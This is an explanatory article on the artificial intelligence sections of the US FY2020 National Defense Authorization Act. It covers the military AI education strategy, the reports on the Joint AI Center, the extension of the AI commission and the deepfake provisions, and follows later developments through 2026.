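# Artificial intelligence provisions of the FY2020 National Defense Authorization Act

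## What the act is and which of its sections concern AI

The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (Public Law 116-92) is a US federal law that set defense policy for the twelve months from October 2019. President Donald Trump signed it on 20 December 2019. A few of its sections concern artificial intelligence (AI). They required the Department of Defense (DoD) to plan AI education for the armed forces and to report regularly on its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office then in charge of speeding the military's use of AI. They also gave the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary advisory body, more time, and required a report, notifications and a prize competition on deepfakes, which are realistic fake video, images and audio made with machine learning.

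Most of the AI provisions require an official to study something and report the results to Congress, so their effect depends on how such requirements work in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). None of them regulates private AI developers or prohibits any military use of AI.

### Authorization, appropriation and the duty to report

Congress has passed an NDAA for every fiscal year since 1962, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2020 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020). Each act authorizes defense spending in detail and sets rules on military pay, weapons purchases and DoD's policy toward other countries.

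Authorization is legal permission to run or fund a program. The money comes from a separate appropriations act. Trump signed the one for fiscal year 2020 on the same day as the NDAA. An agency with authorization but no appropriation has no money to carry out the program. The Congressional Research Service still considers the NDAA a fairly reliable indicator of how Congress feels about funding particular programs.

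The FY2020 act authorized $729.9 billion, $12.0 billion less than the Trump administration had requested. Some sources give the figure as $738 billion, including WilmerHale's client note *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019). The gap of about $8 billion matches the defense-related spending in the president's request that fell outside the NDAA's scope. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), DoD's unclassified AI investments rose from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $927 million in fiscal year 2020. The 2020 figure is roughly an eighth of one percent of the sum authorized.

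A reporting requirement is a legal duty on an official to send Congress a report, plan or notice, usually by a set date. Missing the date normally has no automatic consequence. Section 232, whose enacted text appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Research and Engineering Generally*, is typical in that it gives the Secretary of Defense 180 days to set up a policy process and sets no penalty for lateness. Pressure to comply has to come from the committees waiting for the document, which can question officials at hearings, ask the Government Accountability Office (the auditor that works for Congress) to investigate, or withhold money in a later bill. Congress sometimes includes a funding restriction in the original act. Section 132 of the same act, for example, limits funds for the CH-53K, a Marine Corps helicopter, pending quarterly updates on the program. The AI sections have no such condition.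 Many reports to the defense and intelligence committees also stay unpublished, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a report is late or was delivered on time but not made public.

### What was in place by 2019

The FY2020 provisions build on the previous year's NDAA, which became law in August 2018. Its section 238 told DoD to coordinate its work on developing AI and moving it into operational use. The Secretary of Defense had one year to designate a senior official for the task, as Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018) explains. Subsection (g) of section 238 supplied a definition of AI with five alternatives:

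- a system that can do its work in changing, unforeseeable conditions with little human supervision, or that learns from experience and gets better as it receives more data;
- a system, in software or hardware, that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
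- a set of techniques, machine learning among them, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals by perceiving, reasoning and acting.

A system need meet only one of the definition's five parts, so the term covers both simple image classifiers and autonomous vehicles. Congress has kept using the definition. For example, the FY2021 NDAA's section on a board of advisors for DoD's AI office borrows it from section 238(g). The AI under consideration in late 2019 was narrow AI, meaning systems that each handle a limited kind of task. The Congressional Research Service reported that November that experts generally expected human-level AI to be many decades away. The FY2020 sections are consistent with this, since they focus on training, staffing and forged video.

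DoD created the JAIC by internal memorandum in June 2018, a few weeks before section 238 was enacted, to speed the use of AI across the military services. No statute fixed the center's size, budget or tasks. By 2019 it was organizing part of its work around what it called National Mission Initiatives. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, mentions two of them in *Highlights FY20 National Defense Authorization Act*, disaster response and predictive maintenance (forecasting when a part of a vehicle or aircraft will fail). Because DoD had founded the center on its own authority, Congress depended largely on DoD for information about it. The reports under section 260 were meant to provide that information on a schedule.

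Congress, by contrast, created the NSCAI, in section 1051 of the FY2019 NDAA, as an independent commission of 15 members. The leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of them, and the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and former Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work was vice chair. The commission was to review advances in AI and recommend how the United States should respond to them to protect national security. It lost working time almost immediately to the partial government shutdown of December 2018 and January 2019, which is the reason Heinrich gives for extending its life.

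### Two bills and one law

The House and Senate each wrote their own FY2020 bill, H.R. 2500 and S. 1790, and numbered the sections differently. Four of the AI provisions appear in the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities' *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2019), the text that this panel of the House Armed Services Committee prepared in June 2019: policy for emerging technology (section 218, enacted as 232), the AI education strategy (225, enacted as 256), the JAIC reports (226, enacted as 260) and the NSCAI extension (1083, enacted as 1735). Section numbers in commentary from that summer can therefore mislead readers who look them up in the enacted law, where section 226, for example, is about a wireless network at the Nevada Test and Training Range.

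In the Senate, Heinrich, a co-founder of the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus, persuaded the Armed Services Committee to adopt several amendments. One added the Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act, a bill introduced on 15 May 2019 to create military careers for computer scientists. Section 230 of the final law appears to be based on it. Another extended the NSCAI, a provision that originated in both chambers. A third secured $7.5 million for commercial AI products and urged the Defense Innovation Unit, DoD's link to technology companies, to work with the JAIC on finding uses for them. Heinrich also had the committee instruct the Comptroller to brief the defense committees on all of DoD's AI investments by 1 September 2019. The act does not include this requirement, which came from the committee and fell due before the NDAA became law.

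The Senate committee reported S. 1790 on 11 June 2019, and the Senate passed it 86 to 8 on 27 June. The House committee reported H.R. 2500 on 19 June, and the House passed it 220 to 197 on 12 July. On 17 September the House took up the Senate's bill, replaced its entire text with that of H.R. 2500 and passed the result by voice vote. This is why the law carries the Senate's bill number.

Negotiators from both chambers then had to produce a single version. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society bulletin *Congress Passes and President Trump Signs FY 2020 NDAA* (2020) describes five months of "contentious, painstaking negotiations" in a Congress where Democrats had taken over the House. The two bills differed on matters unrelated to AI, such as benefits for military widows and widowers and DoD's restrictions on transgender service. The conference report, with the agreed text, came out on 9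 December. The House approved it by 377 to 48 on 11 December, and the Senate by 86 to 8 on 17 December. Trump signed it on 20 December at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland.

The deepfake sections and the other sections numbered in the 5700s come from the authorization legislation for the intelligence agencies, which Congress attached to the NDAA in 2019. The Senate-passed bill, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020*, already had a separate division for intelligence, which became Division E in the final law. Division E's duties fall mainly on the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the US intelligence community. The U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*, the codified form of section 5709, accordingly requires the DNI to report to the intelligence committees but not to the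 armed services committees.

### The main AI sections

The table lists the seven principal sections as enacted. If a section sets its deadline as a number of days after the act's signing, the calendar date follows in brackets. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research funding agency under the DNI, is responsible for the prize in section 5724. "Machine-manipulated media" is the act's term for deepfakes.

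| Section | Duty | Responsible official | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 221 | See that DoD follows published work on AI, including adversaries' investments and capabilities | DoD's senior official for AI under section 238 | None; a continuing task |
| 256 | Write a strategy for educating service members about AI, with a plan to carry it out | Secretary of Defense | 270 days (15 September 2020) |
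| 260 | Report on the JAIC | Secretary of Defense | 90 days (19 March 2020), then twice a year |
| 1735 | Complete the commission's work on an extended timetable | NSCAI | Postpones the commission's own dates |
| 5709 | Report on foreign use of deepfakes, and notify Congress of foreign deepfake operations aimed at US elections | DNI | 180 days (17 June 2020) for the report; notices as cases arise |
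| 5711 | Analyze the intelligence agencies' main AI projects and brief Congress on them | DNI | 180 days (17 June 2020) for the analysis; briefings at intervals |
| 5724 | Run a prize competition for technology that detects machine-manipulated media | Director of IARPA | No launch date |

### The smaller provisions

Section 221, "Understanding of investments in artificial intelligence and development of capabilities by adversaries," amends section 238 of the FY2019 NDAA to give the senior AI official another task. The official must ensure that suitable parts of DoD review American and foreign open-source publications that advance AI research or improve the Secretary's understanding of adversaries' investments and the capabilities they are developing. "Open-source" is used in the intelligence sense, meaning material that anyone can obtain, such as journal articles and company announcements.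 The amendment does not require a report, so it gives Congress no regular way to learn whether the reviews take place or what comes of them.

Section 230 makes it DoD policy to treat digital expertise and software development as core competencies of both the civilian and the military workforce. The section covers AI because its definition of "digital engineering" includes data science, machine learning and the management of AI products. DoD had until 1 May 2020 to send Congress a plan for recruiting, training and keeping people with these skills. Heinrich had argued that the military should treat coding much as it treats mission-critical foreign languages. The Senate committee's version required a Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer and a plan from each service for new career tracks. The enacted text allows the Secretary of Defense to appoint such an officer but doesn't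 require it, and leaves the career tracks to the discretion of the secretaries of the military departments.

Section 232 requires DoD to establish a standing process by 17 June 2020 for writing and continuously updating policy on emerging technologies while it develops them. The Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities had complained that DoD was investing heavily in AI, hypersonic weapons and directed energy without a cohesive policy on developing and using them, including for offensive purposes. The Secretary must specify a role in the process for each of several senior officials, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, three under secretaries and the heads of the military departments. Commanders whose forces would use the resulting weapons also have a role.

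The process must include continuous legal review of weapons that incorporate emerging technology and of treaties that the technology may affect. This is the closest the AI provisions come to the law of autonomous weapons, but it requires only a review and sets no standard that a weapon must meet. The definition of emerging technology includes AI, quantum computing, robotics, biotechnology and several other technologies, and the Secretary may add more. The subcommittee's draft called for a report to the defense committees, but the final text calls only for a briefing within 30 days after the process is established, and a briefing can leave much less of a written record.

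Section 5708, one of two further provisions on the intelligence agencies, gives the DNI a year to report on their use of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *US defense bill requires comprehensive deepfake weaponization countermeasures initiative* covered this requirement together with the deepfake sections. The section opens with Congress's nonbinding opinion that using the technology to suppress dissent or to disadvantage people by race, religion or sex is contrary to American values. The report must address how accurate the systems are for different groups of people, whether agencies test the products they buy, and whether their policies protect privacy and civil liberties. The section does not restrict any use of facial recognition in the meantime.

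By 2019 the intelligence community had an AI strategy, *Augmenting Intelligence Using Machines*, and individual agencies were running their own projects. Section 5711 requires the Director of National Intelligence to analyze whether the major projects follow that strategy and whether they complement or duplicate one another. Periodic briefings then let Congress keep track of the projects after the first analysis is out of date.

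## The AI education strategy for the armed forces

The AI education strategy required by section 256 and its implementation plan were due to the congressional defense committees by 15 September 2020. DoD later published the strategy, so outsiders can compare what Congress ordered with what DoD did.

### What the section requires

The strategy had to cover service members "in relevant occupational fields." Congress did not list the fields, and it left out DoD's civilian employees. The strategy also had to include a curriculum that would give these service members a basic knowledge of AI. MeriTalk's *AI Training Priority for Departing JAIC Director* gives the required subjects:

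- the design of AI systems;
- software coding;
- potential military uses of AI and their effect on strategy and doctrine (the principles by which forces fight);
- how AI reaches decisions through machine learning and neural networks;
- the potential biases and weaknesses of AI;
- ethical issues relating to AI.

The items on decisions, biases and weaknesses are related. In machine learning, developers supply many examples instead of writing out the rules for a decision, and an algorithm adjusts numbers inside the system until its outputs fit the examples. A neural network is a common form of such a system, with the numbers arranged across layers of simple connected units. A system trained mostly on video of desert roads may do badly in a forest, and its output may give the operator no sign of the problem. Someone who understands the training process has a reason to ask what examples were used.

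Coding fits less easily under "basic knowledge," since most people who use an AI tool will never program one. The section does not specify how much of each subject a service member should learn, and it sets no number of hours or students and no test. Either a short course for a few specialties or years of instruction for many could satisfy the wording. The section required DoD only to produce a strategy and a plan, so DoD could comply before anyone had taken a class.

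### The JAIC's response

The JAIC took on the work. At an online event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on 29 May 2020, JAIC's first director, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, described section 256 as one of the JAIC's "cornerstone projects" for the next year. He said that calling it a "formidable task" would be a "gross understatement," MeriTalk reported. Shanahan was about to retire, and DoD had not yet announced a successor.

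Shanahan estimated that training the department would take five to ten years, or until sometime between 2025 and 2030. The deadline was less than four months away, so he evidently expected the work to continue well after the document reached Congress. He praised the military services' work so far but thought DoD would also need help from Congress. One idea was a legislative proposal to pay service members for coding skills, as the military pays linguists for languages. Senator Heinrich had made the same comparison in 2019.

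### The 2020 strategy

DoD dated its AI Education Strategy September 2020, the month of the deadline. The strategy was public by 31 October, when NWC Foundation's *DoD Releases AI Education Strategy* (2020) appeared. The strategy's main objective was "to accelerate the delivery of AI capabilities at scale." This is more ambitious than teaching basic knowledge, and it makes education a means of getting AI products into use.

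*Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of how DoD manages its AI workforce, reports that DoD developed the strategy after concluding that it could not compete with industry for the large numbers of experienced AI specialists it needed. The strategy has four pillars: AI awareness for senior leaders, a common foundation for the digital workforce, a cadre of integrated product teams to deliver AI capabilities, and a system for certifying and tracking AI talent. An integrated product team brings together people from different specialties to develop and field a product.

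DoD divided its entire workforce into six "archetypes," groups with similar needs for AI education and training, to decide who should learn what. The archetypes are Lead AI, Drive AI, Create AI, Embed AI, Facilitate AI and Employ AI. They include people who create AI tools, people who run AI systems to support end users, and people who change culture and policy so that DoD can adopt AI responsibly. DoD also used the archetypes to prioritize actions and investments and to decide how to manage costs.

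The archetypes cover the whole workforce, whereas in section 256 Congress had asked only about service members in relevant fields. They also group people by what they do with AI, instead of prescribing one list of subjects for everyone in the curriculum, as the law did. Grouping them this way is a sensible answer to the coding problem, because programming is necessary for someone who builds a model but not for a general deciding whether to buy it.

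An enlisted airman might run software that picks out vehicles in surveillance video for intelligence analysts. Section 256 covers this airman if the Secretary treats the specialty as a relevant field, and the curriculum then includes everything from coding to doctrine. The strategy bases training on the airman's role, which is to run an AI system for end users. The airman would need the common foundation and, if assigned to an integrated product team, enough technical knowledge to work with the developers. The strategy would also cover a civilian doing the same job, whom section 256 would not cover.

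Under the fourth pillar, DoD should also be able to find the airman when it needs those skills. GAO found that the Air Force had created six "special experience identifiers," codes that it adds to the personnel records of enlisted members with AI experience or training. Tracking of these skills was much weaker elsewhere in DoD.

### From the strategy to actual courses

In September 2021, a year after the strategy, the JAIC interviewed people from 16 DoD organizations about their AI workforces. Eleven of the organizations said they had not started their own workforce strategies partly because there was no definition of "AI workforce". A survey the JAIC ran over the following months shows that a definition was hard to write because job titles are a poor guide to who works on AI. Of the 93 civilians who responded, all of whom considered their work to be AI work, just over a quarter were operations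 researchers. The others included computer scientists, information technology specialists and meteorologists. The sample was too small and self-selected to represent DoD as a whole.

DoD could offer courses for a general audience without waiting for a definition. In August 2022 it piloted introductory training for about 1,200 employees, according to Nextgov's *DOD launches platform to educate workforce on AI basics* (2023). Of those who answered a survey afterward, 91% said the content had broadened their understanding of AI, and 97% found it relevant to their role. These figures are encouraging for a first course, but they measure satisfaction rather than skills such as spotting a biased model.

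By then the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) had replaced the JAIC. CDAO (2023) announced in its course catalog that people across DoD would have access to MIT Horizon, an online library of articles, videos, podcasts and e-books on emerging technology. The office had arranged some of this material into two learning pathways, one on big data analytics and one on AI. The catalog's other providers were MIT's Sloan School of Management, Stanford University with the Naval Postgraduate School, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

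DoD tested the online service with staff at U.S. Special Operations Command and U.S. Central Command in the summer of 2023 and opened it widely that November under the name Digital On-Demand. Anyone with a military email address could create an account through Digital University, a training site run by the Air Force and Space Force. The airman in the example could therefore get the common foundation about three years after the strategy called for it.

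### Why DoD cannot count its AI workforce

In December 2023, GAO concluded that DoD could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. DoD therefore could not assess its current AI workforce or forecast its future needs. It also could not tell from enrollment figures alone whether the strategy had reached the right people.

DoD usually solves this problem in two stages. It first defines a workforce precisely enough to decide who belongs to it, then marks those people or positions with a code in its personnel data systems. For AI, it had completed part of the first stage. Officials had written five AI "work roles," each a set of tasks with the knowledge and skills they require, and in September 2022 DoD added them to its framework for cyber staff. Each role has a three-digit code.

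Most of the remaining work was administrative. DoD still had to load the codes into its data systems, decide which skills were essential to each role, set qualifications for the roles and update its workforce guidance. The CDAO had briefed other offices on what they might have to do, but had not assigned them the work or set a timetable.

CDAO officials told GAO that they wanted to wait for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which defines occupations for the whole federal government. OPM had decided not to create a separate AI occupation, because AI work occurs in many existing ones, and was instead preparing guidance on classifying AI jobs. GAO saw no need to wait, since it expected the guidance to be ready long before DoD could finish its own steps. The guidance then ran late and was still awaiting approval when the audit came out. GAO's position was still the stronger one, because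 DoD's data systems could already accept the codes and the CDAO had the authority to tell other offices to start.

GAO made three recommendations, and DoD partially agreed with each. The table shows what DoD proposed in August 2024 and how GAO rated its progress in September 2025.

| Recommendation | DoD's plan of August 2024 | Status in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for the remaining steps | Issue guidance and designate AI officials and workforce managers across DoD by the end of March 2027 | Open |
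| Set a timeline for the steps | Code the work roles by September 2026; more funding needed | Open |
| Align the civilian staffing plan with DoD's strategic plans on AI | Revised plan for fiscal years 2024–2025, with pilot programs for hiring AI talent | Partially addressed |

DoD had sent GAO nothing further on any of the three recommendations in the year or so before that rating. DoD's target date for coding the work roles has since passed. On the third recommendation, auditors found that the revised staffing plan covered AI hiring but still used overlapping terms such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent." The wording matters because the military services base their own staffing plans on the department's.

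### The FY2025 amendment

Congress amended section 256 in the FY2025 NDAA, enacted in December 2024. Section 222 of that act adds a subsection (d), whose text appears in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 222*, an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies. The new subsection closely follows, and probably comes from, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Next Generation Military Education Act* (2024), a bill from Representative Rick Larsen's office with the same heading and opening words.

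The new subsection required the CDAO, working with the Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness, to develop distance education courses within 180 days (by 21 June 2025). The courses must cover the foundational concepts of AI and machine learning, as well as the responsible and ethical design, development, acquisition, deployment and use of AI applications. The Secretary of Defense also had to report to the defense committees on the CDAO's progress within 270 days (by 19 September 2025).

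Subsection (d) is firmer than the original section in one respect, because it requires DoD to provide courses that members of the armed forces can take, not just a plan. It drops the limit to relevant occupational fields, removes coding and military doctrine from the list of subjects, and makes buying AI a separate subject. The CDAO only has to make the courses available, and service members do not have to enroll.

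Section 232 of the same act requires the Secretary to expand and promote Digital On-Demand across DoD, according to a guide to the act's AI provisions by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which runs the AGORA database. Section 221 is about defining and identifying the AI workforce. It requires DoD to have a recruitment officer for digital engineering, which section 230 of the FY2020 act had left optional. It also gave the Secretary 240 days to brief Congress on which positions the AI workforce included and which others it should include, according to the text reproduced in AGORA. GAO had found DoD unable to answer similar questions a year earlier.

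DoD offers distance learning on AI. In July 2026 the CDAO's training page still directed visitors to the 2020 strategy, Digital University and MIT Horizon, all of which predate section 222. MIT Horizon covers the foundational concepts that the section asks for, and DoD might count it toward the requirement. Its listing on the page does not establish that the CDAO developed the required courses, particularly those on ethical design and acquisition, or that the committees received the progress report.

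### What DoD teaches in 2026

Far more people now need some AI training than the drafters of section 256 had in mind. CDAO (2026) announced in June 2026 that GenAI.mil, DoD's platform for commercial generative AI, had attracted more than 1.6 million users in its first six months. DoD has somewhat over three million personnel, so around half had tried it. Clerks, contracting officers and logisticians all use the same chatbots, so almost any occupational field could now count as relevant.

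DoD has offered every employee free training on GenAI.mil since the platform launched. The CDAO described the sessions as a way to build confidence in using AI and help staff realize its full potential. By September 2026 DoD had added ChatGPT and Grok, with live and on-demand training for each, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told all personnel to log in, learn the tool and use it in their work immediately. Training in a particular product can be useful, but it differs from the section 256 curriculum, which was meant to teach how AI systems reach their outputs and where they fail.

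Most of this DoD training is optional for staff, but the Marine Corps made "Basic AI" training mandatory in 2026, DefenseScoop reported. According to MeriTalk, the Corps' AI lead said in July that the spread of GenAI.mil would depend partly on workforce training, leadership engagement and practical examples.

Section 1515 of the FY2026 NDAA also requires DoD to include AI considerations in its existing cybersecurity training for personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This could provide some AI instruction to people who would not take an optional course, although it would cover only the security side of AI.

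## Reports on the Joint AI Center and more time for the AI commission

Section 260 required the Secretary of Defense to report on the JAIC to the congressional defense committees twice a year. The first report was due on 19 March 2020 and the duty ran through the end of 2023, so the committees should have received about eight. Each report had to cover:

- the center's mission, structure and staffing, including how many military, civilian and contractor personnel worked for it;
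- its initiatives, with the activities, investments and contracts under each and the progress so far;
- how it avoided duplicating other DoD work and turned research into operational tools;
- its work with companies, universities, national laboratories and allies;
- the measures it used to judge its own effectiveness;
- new AI policies from DoD's Chief Information Officer, and any ethical guidelines for DoD's use of AI;
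- steps to protect AI systems from attempts to falsify the information they use or provide.

The Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities, which drafted the House version, wanted the reports to show how the center was coordinating AI work scattered across DoD. DoD does not appear to have published any of them.

### What the act gave the center

Section 260 gave the JAIC no new powers. The center was still based on a DoD memorandum, and its director could not control the military services' AI projects, budgets or staff. Section 221 did indirectly give the director one new duty, to have DoD follow published AI research. The duty fell to DoD's senior official for AI, and Deputy Secretary of Defense David Norquist had named the JAIC director to that role in October 2019, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized*. The appointment came about two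 months after the deadline in section 238 of the FY2019 act.

Section 260 doesn't authorize any money either. The act authorizes DoD's research spending program by program in separate funding tables. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows that DoD requested $208.8 million for the JAIC for fiscal year 2020. That is a little over a fifth of the $927 million the Congressional Research Service counted as DoD's unclassified AI investment for the year. Most of the work the JAIC was supposed to coordinate was in other organizations' budgets.

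The center's longer-term funding was unclear. The same budget document projected only $34.1 million a year for 2021 through 2024, bringing the five-year total to about $345 million. But in the summer of 2018, DoD had said it planned to spend $1.7 billion on the center over five years, according to C4ISRNET's *How Congress wants DoD to tackle AI and machine learning in 2019* (2018). Other budget lines may account for part of the difference.

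### What RAND found

The research organization RAND published a study of DoD's AI work in December 2019, just as Congress was finishing the act. Congress had required an assessment from Shanahan, the JAIC's director, who hired RAND to write it. Between April and August 2019, RAND's researchers interviewed 102 people: 59 DoD officials, nine officials from other federal agencies, 25 people from industry and nine academics. They also searched the 2020 budget for AI spending, but the annex with the results is not public.

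RAND supported the idea of a central AI office but concluded that DoD had not given the JAIC the visibility, authority or resources to do its job, "making it exceedingly difficult for the JAIC to succeed." Even after Norquist's decision, which came too late for the study to consider, the center could offer the services guidance but not direct them. Many of the people RAND interviewed were unsure what the JAIC was for or how it related to the services' own AI programs. RAND thought DoD's leaders might not have settled these questions themselves.

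The study offered two remedies. Congress could give the JAIC legal authority over AI budgets and personnel in the services, although this would reverse its recent policy of returning power over weapons programs to the service chiefs. Or DoD could work within existing law by strengthening each service's AI organization and forming a council of those organizations' heads, which the JAIC director would chair but not control. Under either option, RAND wanted five-year plans with clear measures of success.

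Some of the problems went well beyond the JAIC. DoD often lacked usable data, and its systems sometimes gave leaders different values for the same item. Its methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring that safety-critical applications would perform safely. RAND expected large-scale use of AI to come first in office functions such as finance and personnel, and much later in combat.

Breaking Defense pointed out that the JAIC commissioned the study, which recommended giving the JAIC more power. This is a reason for caution about the recommendation, but less so about the problems the study found, since a study written to please the JAIC would be unlikely to report that people across DoD could not explain the JAIC's purpose. The public figures also show how hard it is to count AI spending. RAND's public version gives only one sum for AI-specific activity, $15 million, which is a tiny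 fraction of the Congressional Research Service's figure because DoD did not separately record AI that formed a small part of a larger program.

### The Inspector General's audit

DoD's Inspector General released an audit of AI governance and security in July 2020. It credited the JAIC with starting on a governance framework, but found important parts missing. DoD still needed a standard definition of AI, a guide to classifying AI information, a reliable way to account for its AI projects, and a strategy for the services to collaborate on similar projects. The audit identified the need for a definition even though it quoted from the one Congress had written into section 238 two years earlier.

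The auditors also looked at how DoD organizations and contractors protected the data behind particular AI projects. They found that basic security controls were inconsistent, with weak password settings and too little monitoring of networks for unusual activity. An intruder could steal the technology or tamper with its training data. The section 260 reports had to describe steps against tampering, but DoD had no complete list of its AI projects, so the JAIC could hardly vouch for all of them.

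In December 2020, Congress used a spending bill to give the JAIC director four months to inventory AI activities across DoD, as described in Army Times' *Congress wants an inventory of all AI projects at the Pentagon*. Lawmakers wanted to see how DoD was spending money on each project. The section 260 reports would not have included this information because they concentrated on the center's own initiatives.

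### How the FY2021 NDAA answered

The FY2021 NDAA became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's veto. It raised the JAIC's standing and let it buy more for itself, but left the military services in control of their own AI budgets. The text appears in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021).

Section 231 of that act added three items to the ten in section 260. The Secretary had to assess DoD's work on technical standards for AI, including its part in international standards bodies. The Secretary also had to report the next job of every service member who had recently left the JAIC, and analyze once a year whether time at the center was harming careers. Ambitious officers will avoid a new office if promotion boards do not value service there, so the last two items could have warned Congress early of a staffing problem.

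The JAIC had answered to DoD's Chief Information Officer. Section 232 required its director to report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense "without intervening authority" for two years, until January 2023. The arrangement could continue after that only if the Deputy Secretary decided to keep it and notified the defense committees at least 30 days before it expired. *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon’s AI center* (Eversden, 2020) interprets the package as a sign of Congress's confidence in the center. A House draft of the bill, available from the National Security Archive, gives the more practical aim of ensuring that the JAIC could see and use DoD's data.

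The enacted section gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to issue regulations allowing the JAIC director to find, obtain, share and reuse data and models belonging to the services and other parts of DoD. For example, if the center needed the Army's maintenance records to predict helicopter engine failures, the director previously had to persuade the Army to share them. With the regulations in place, the director could cite them and, if the Army still refused, take the dispute directly to the Deputy Secretary. The director still could not order the Army to spend money on the resulting tool.

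Section 233 required the Secretary to appoint outside experts to a board of advisors. The board was to meet at least quarterly, advise on strategy, ethics, staffing and hardware, and report to the defense committees each year through September 2024. Another provision let the JAIC director buy up to $75 million of AI systems a year, according to a legal summary on LexBlog. An office without this authority has to use another agency's contracting staff and wait its turn. The limit was about a third of the center's 2020 budget request, so the JAIC would still have needed other buyers for much of its work.

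Congress thus adopted neither of RAND's plans in full. Direct access to the Deputy Secretary gave the director a better chance of winning arguments with the services, but only if the Deputy Secretary cared enough about AI to take the director's side.

### From the JAIC to the CDAO

In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the CDAO's office, which began work in February 2022. By June it had absorbed the JAIC, DoD's chief data officer, and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. The CDAO reported to the Deputy Secretary, as the JAIC had. Putting data and AI under one official made sense because RAND had found that access to data was one of the JAIC's main difficulties.

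The FY2021 act's definition of the JAIC includes "any successor," so the sections on the direct line and the board of advisors carried over to the CDAO. Congress also gave the CDAO new tasks, which appear in the notes to the U.S. Code. The FY2024 NDAA, for example, required it to develop a program that rewards people for finding flaws in the large AI models DoD was adopting. The act also required DoD, through the CDAO, to set up a process for checking AI systems against a responsible-AI framework. DoD must report any system that fails and try to fix it. If that doesn't work, DoD must stop using the system until an effective fix is possible.

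Congress legislated on access to data three times in three years, which suggests that the services had not been sharing it freely. In the FY2023 NDAA it told the Deputy Secretary to hold the heads of DoD's components accountable for making their data available, as a May 2021 memorandum already required. A year later it authorized the CDAO to "access and control" data from any component on the Secretary's behalf, a much stronger power than any the JAIC had in 2019.

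The CDAO lost its direct reporting line in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The two-year guarantee in section 232 had long since expired. In 2026 the office has more legal power over data than the JAIC ever had, but it is a step further from the top of DoD than the JAIC was in 2021. It remains active, most visibly as the operator of GenAI.mil. In June 2026 Harrigan (2026), a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* to write the CDAO into section 238 as the leader of DoD's AI coordination. Making the role statutory would leave DoD less freedom to reassign it.

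The reporting requirement in section 260 lapsed at the end of 2023, about eighteen months after DoD merged the JAIC into the CDAO. By then Congress had required annual briefings on DoD's priority data and AI projects, but those ended in December 2025. Many narrower reports and briefings remain, each tied to a particular program. None regularly gives the committees an account of the whole office, from staffing to contracts, as section 260 required.

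### A later deadline for the commission

Section 1735 gave the NSCAI more time. C4ISRNET reported that the commission was to meet until October 2020 under the agreement that created it. The Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities proposed delaying the commission's reports by 180 days and ending its work on 1 March 2021. The commission delivered its final report on that day and closed in October 2021.

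The subcommittee's summary gives no reason for the delay. Senator Heinrich attributed it to the government shutdown, which lasted 35 days. The extension of about six months is far longer than the shutdown, but a new commission also has to hire staff and obtain security clearances, and the NSCAI held its first full meeting only in March 2019. The proposal met little resistance and even appears in S. 2731, a fallback bill made up largely of expiring authorities, whose contents are listed on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor.

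The extension kept the commission open while Congress settled the text of the FY2021 NDAA in December 2020. On the original timetable, the commission would have closed two months earlier, leaving no one to argue for its proposals in the final negotiations.

### From recommendations to law

The commission sent Congress recommendations every quarter, in time for the yearly defense bill, instead of saving all its advice for a final report. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (March 2020) covers research spending, the use of AI in DoD, the workforce, computer hardware and 5G networks, cooperation with allies, and ethics. It also includes a table of proposed funding and an appendix of draft legislation that members of Congress could introduce with few changes.

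When the House committee considered its FY2021 bill, Representative Elise Stefanik offered a package of the commission's recommendations. Committee records list the package in a group of amendments for a single vote (House Armed Services Committee, 2020). Representative Jim Langevin, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for AI, sponsored other recommendations. Four commissioners testified in September 2020 at the hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*.

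The commission also urged negotiators to keep its proposals on university research and on a committee of Pentagon and intelligence officials to guide AI priorities, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations In Final Version Of the NDAA*. The final law includes a weaker version of the committee. Section 236 provides only that the Secretary of Defense "may" establish it, and the members it lists are all DoD officials, with no seat for the Director of National Intelligence.

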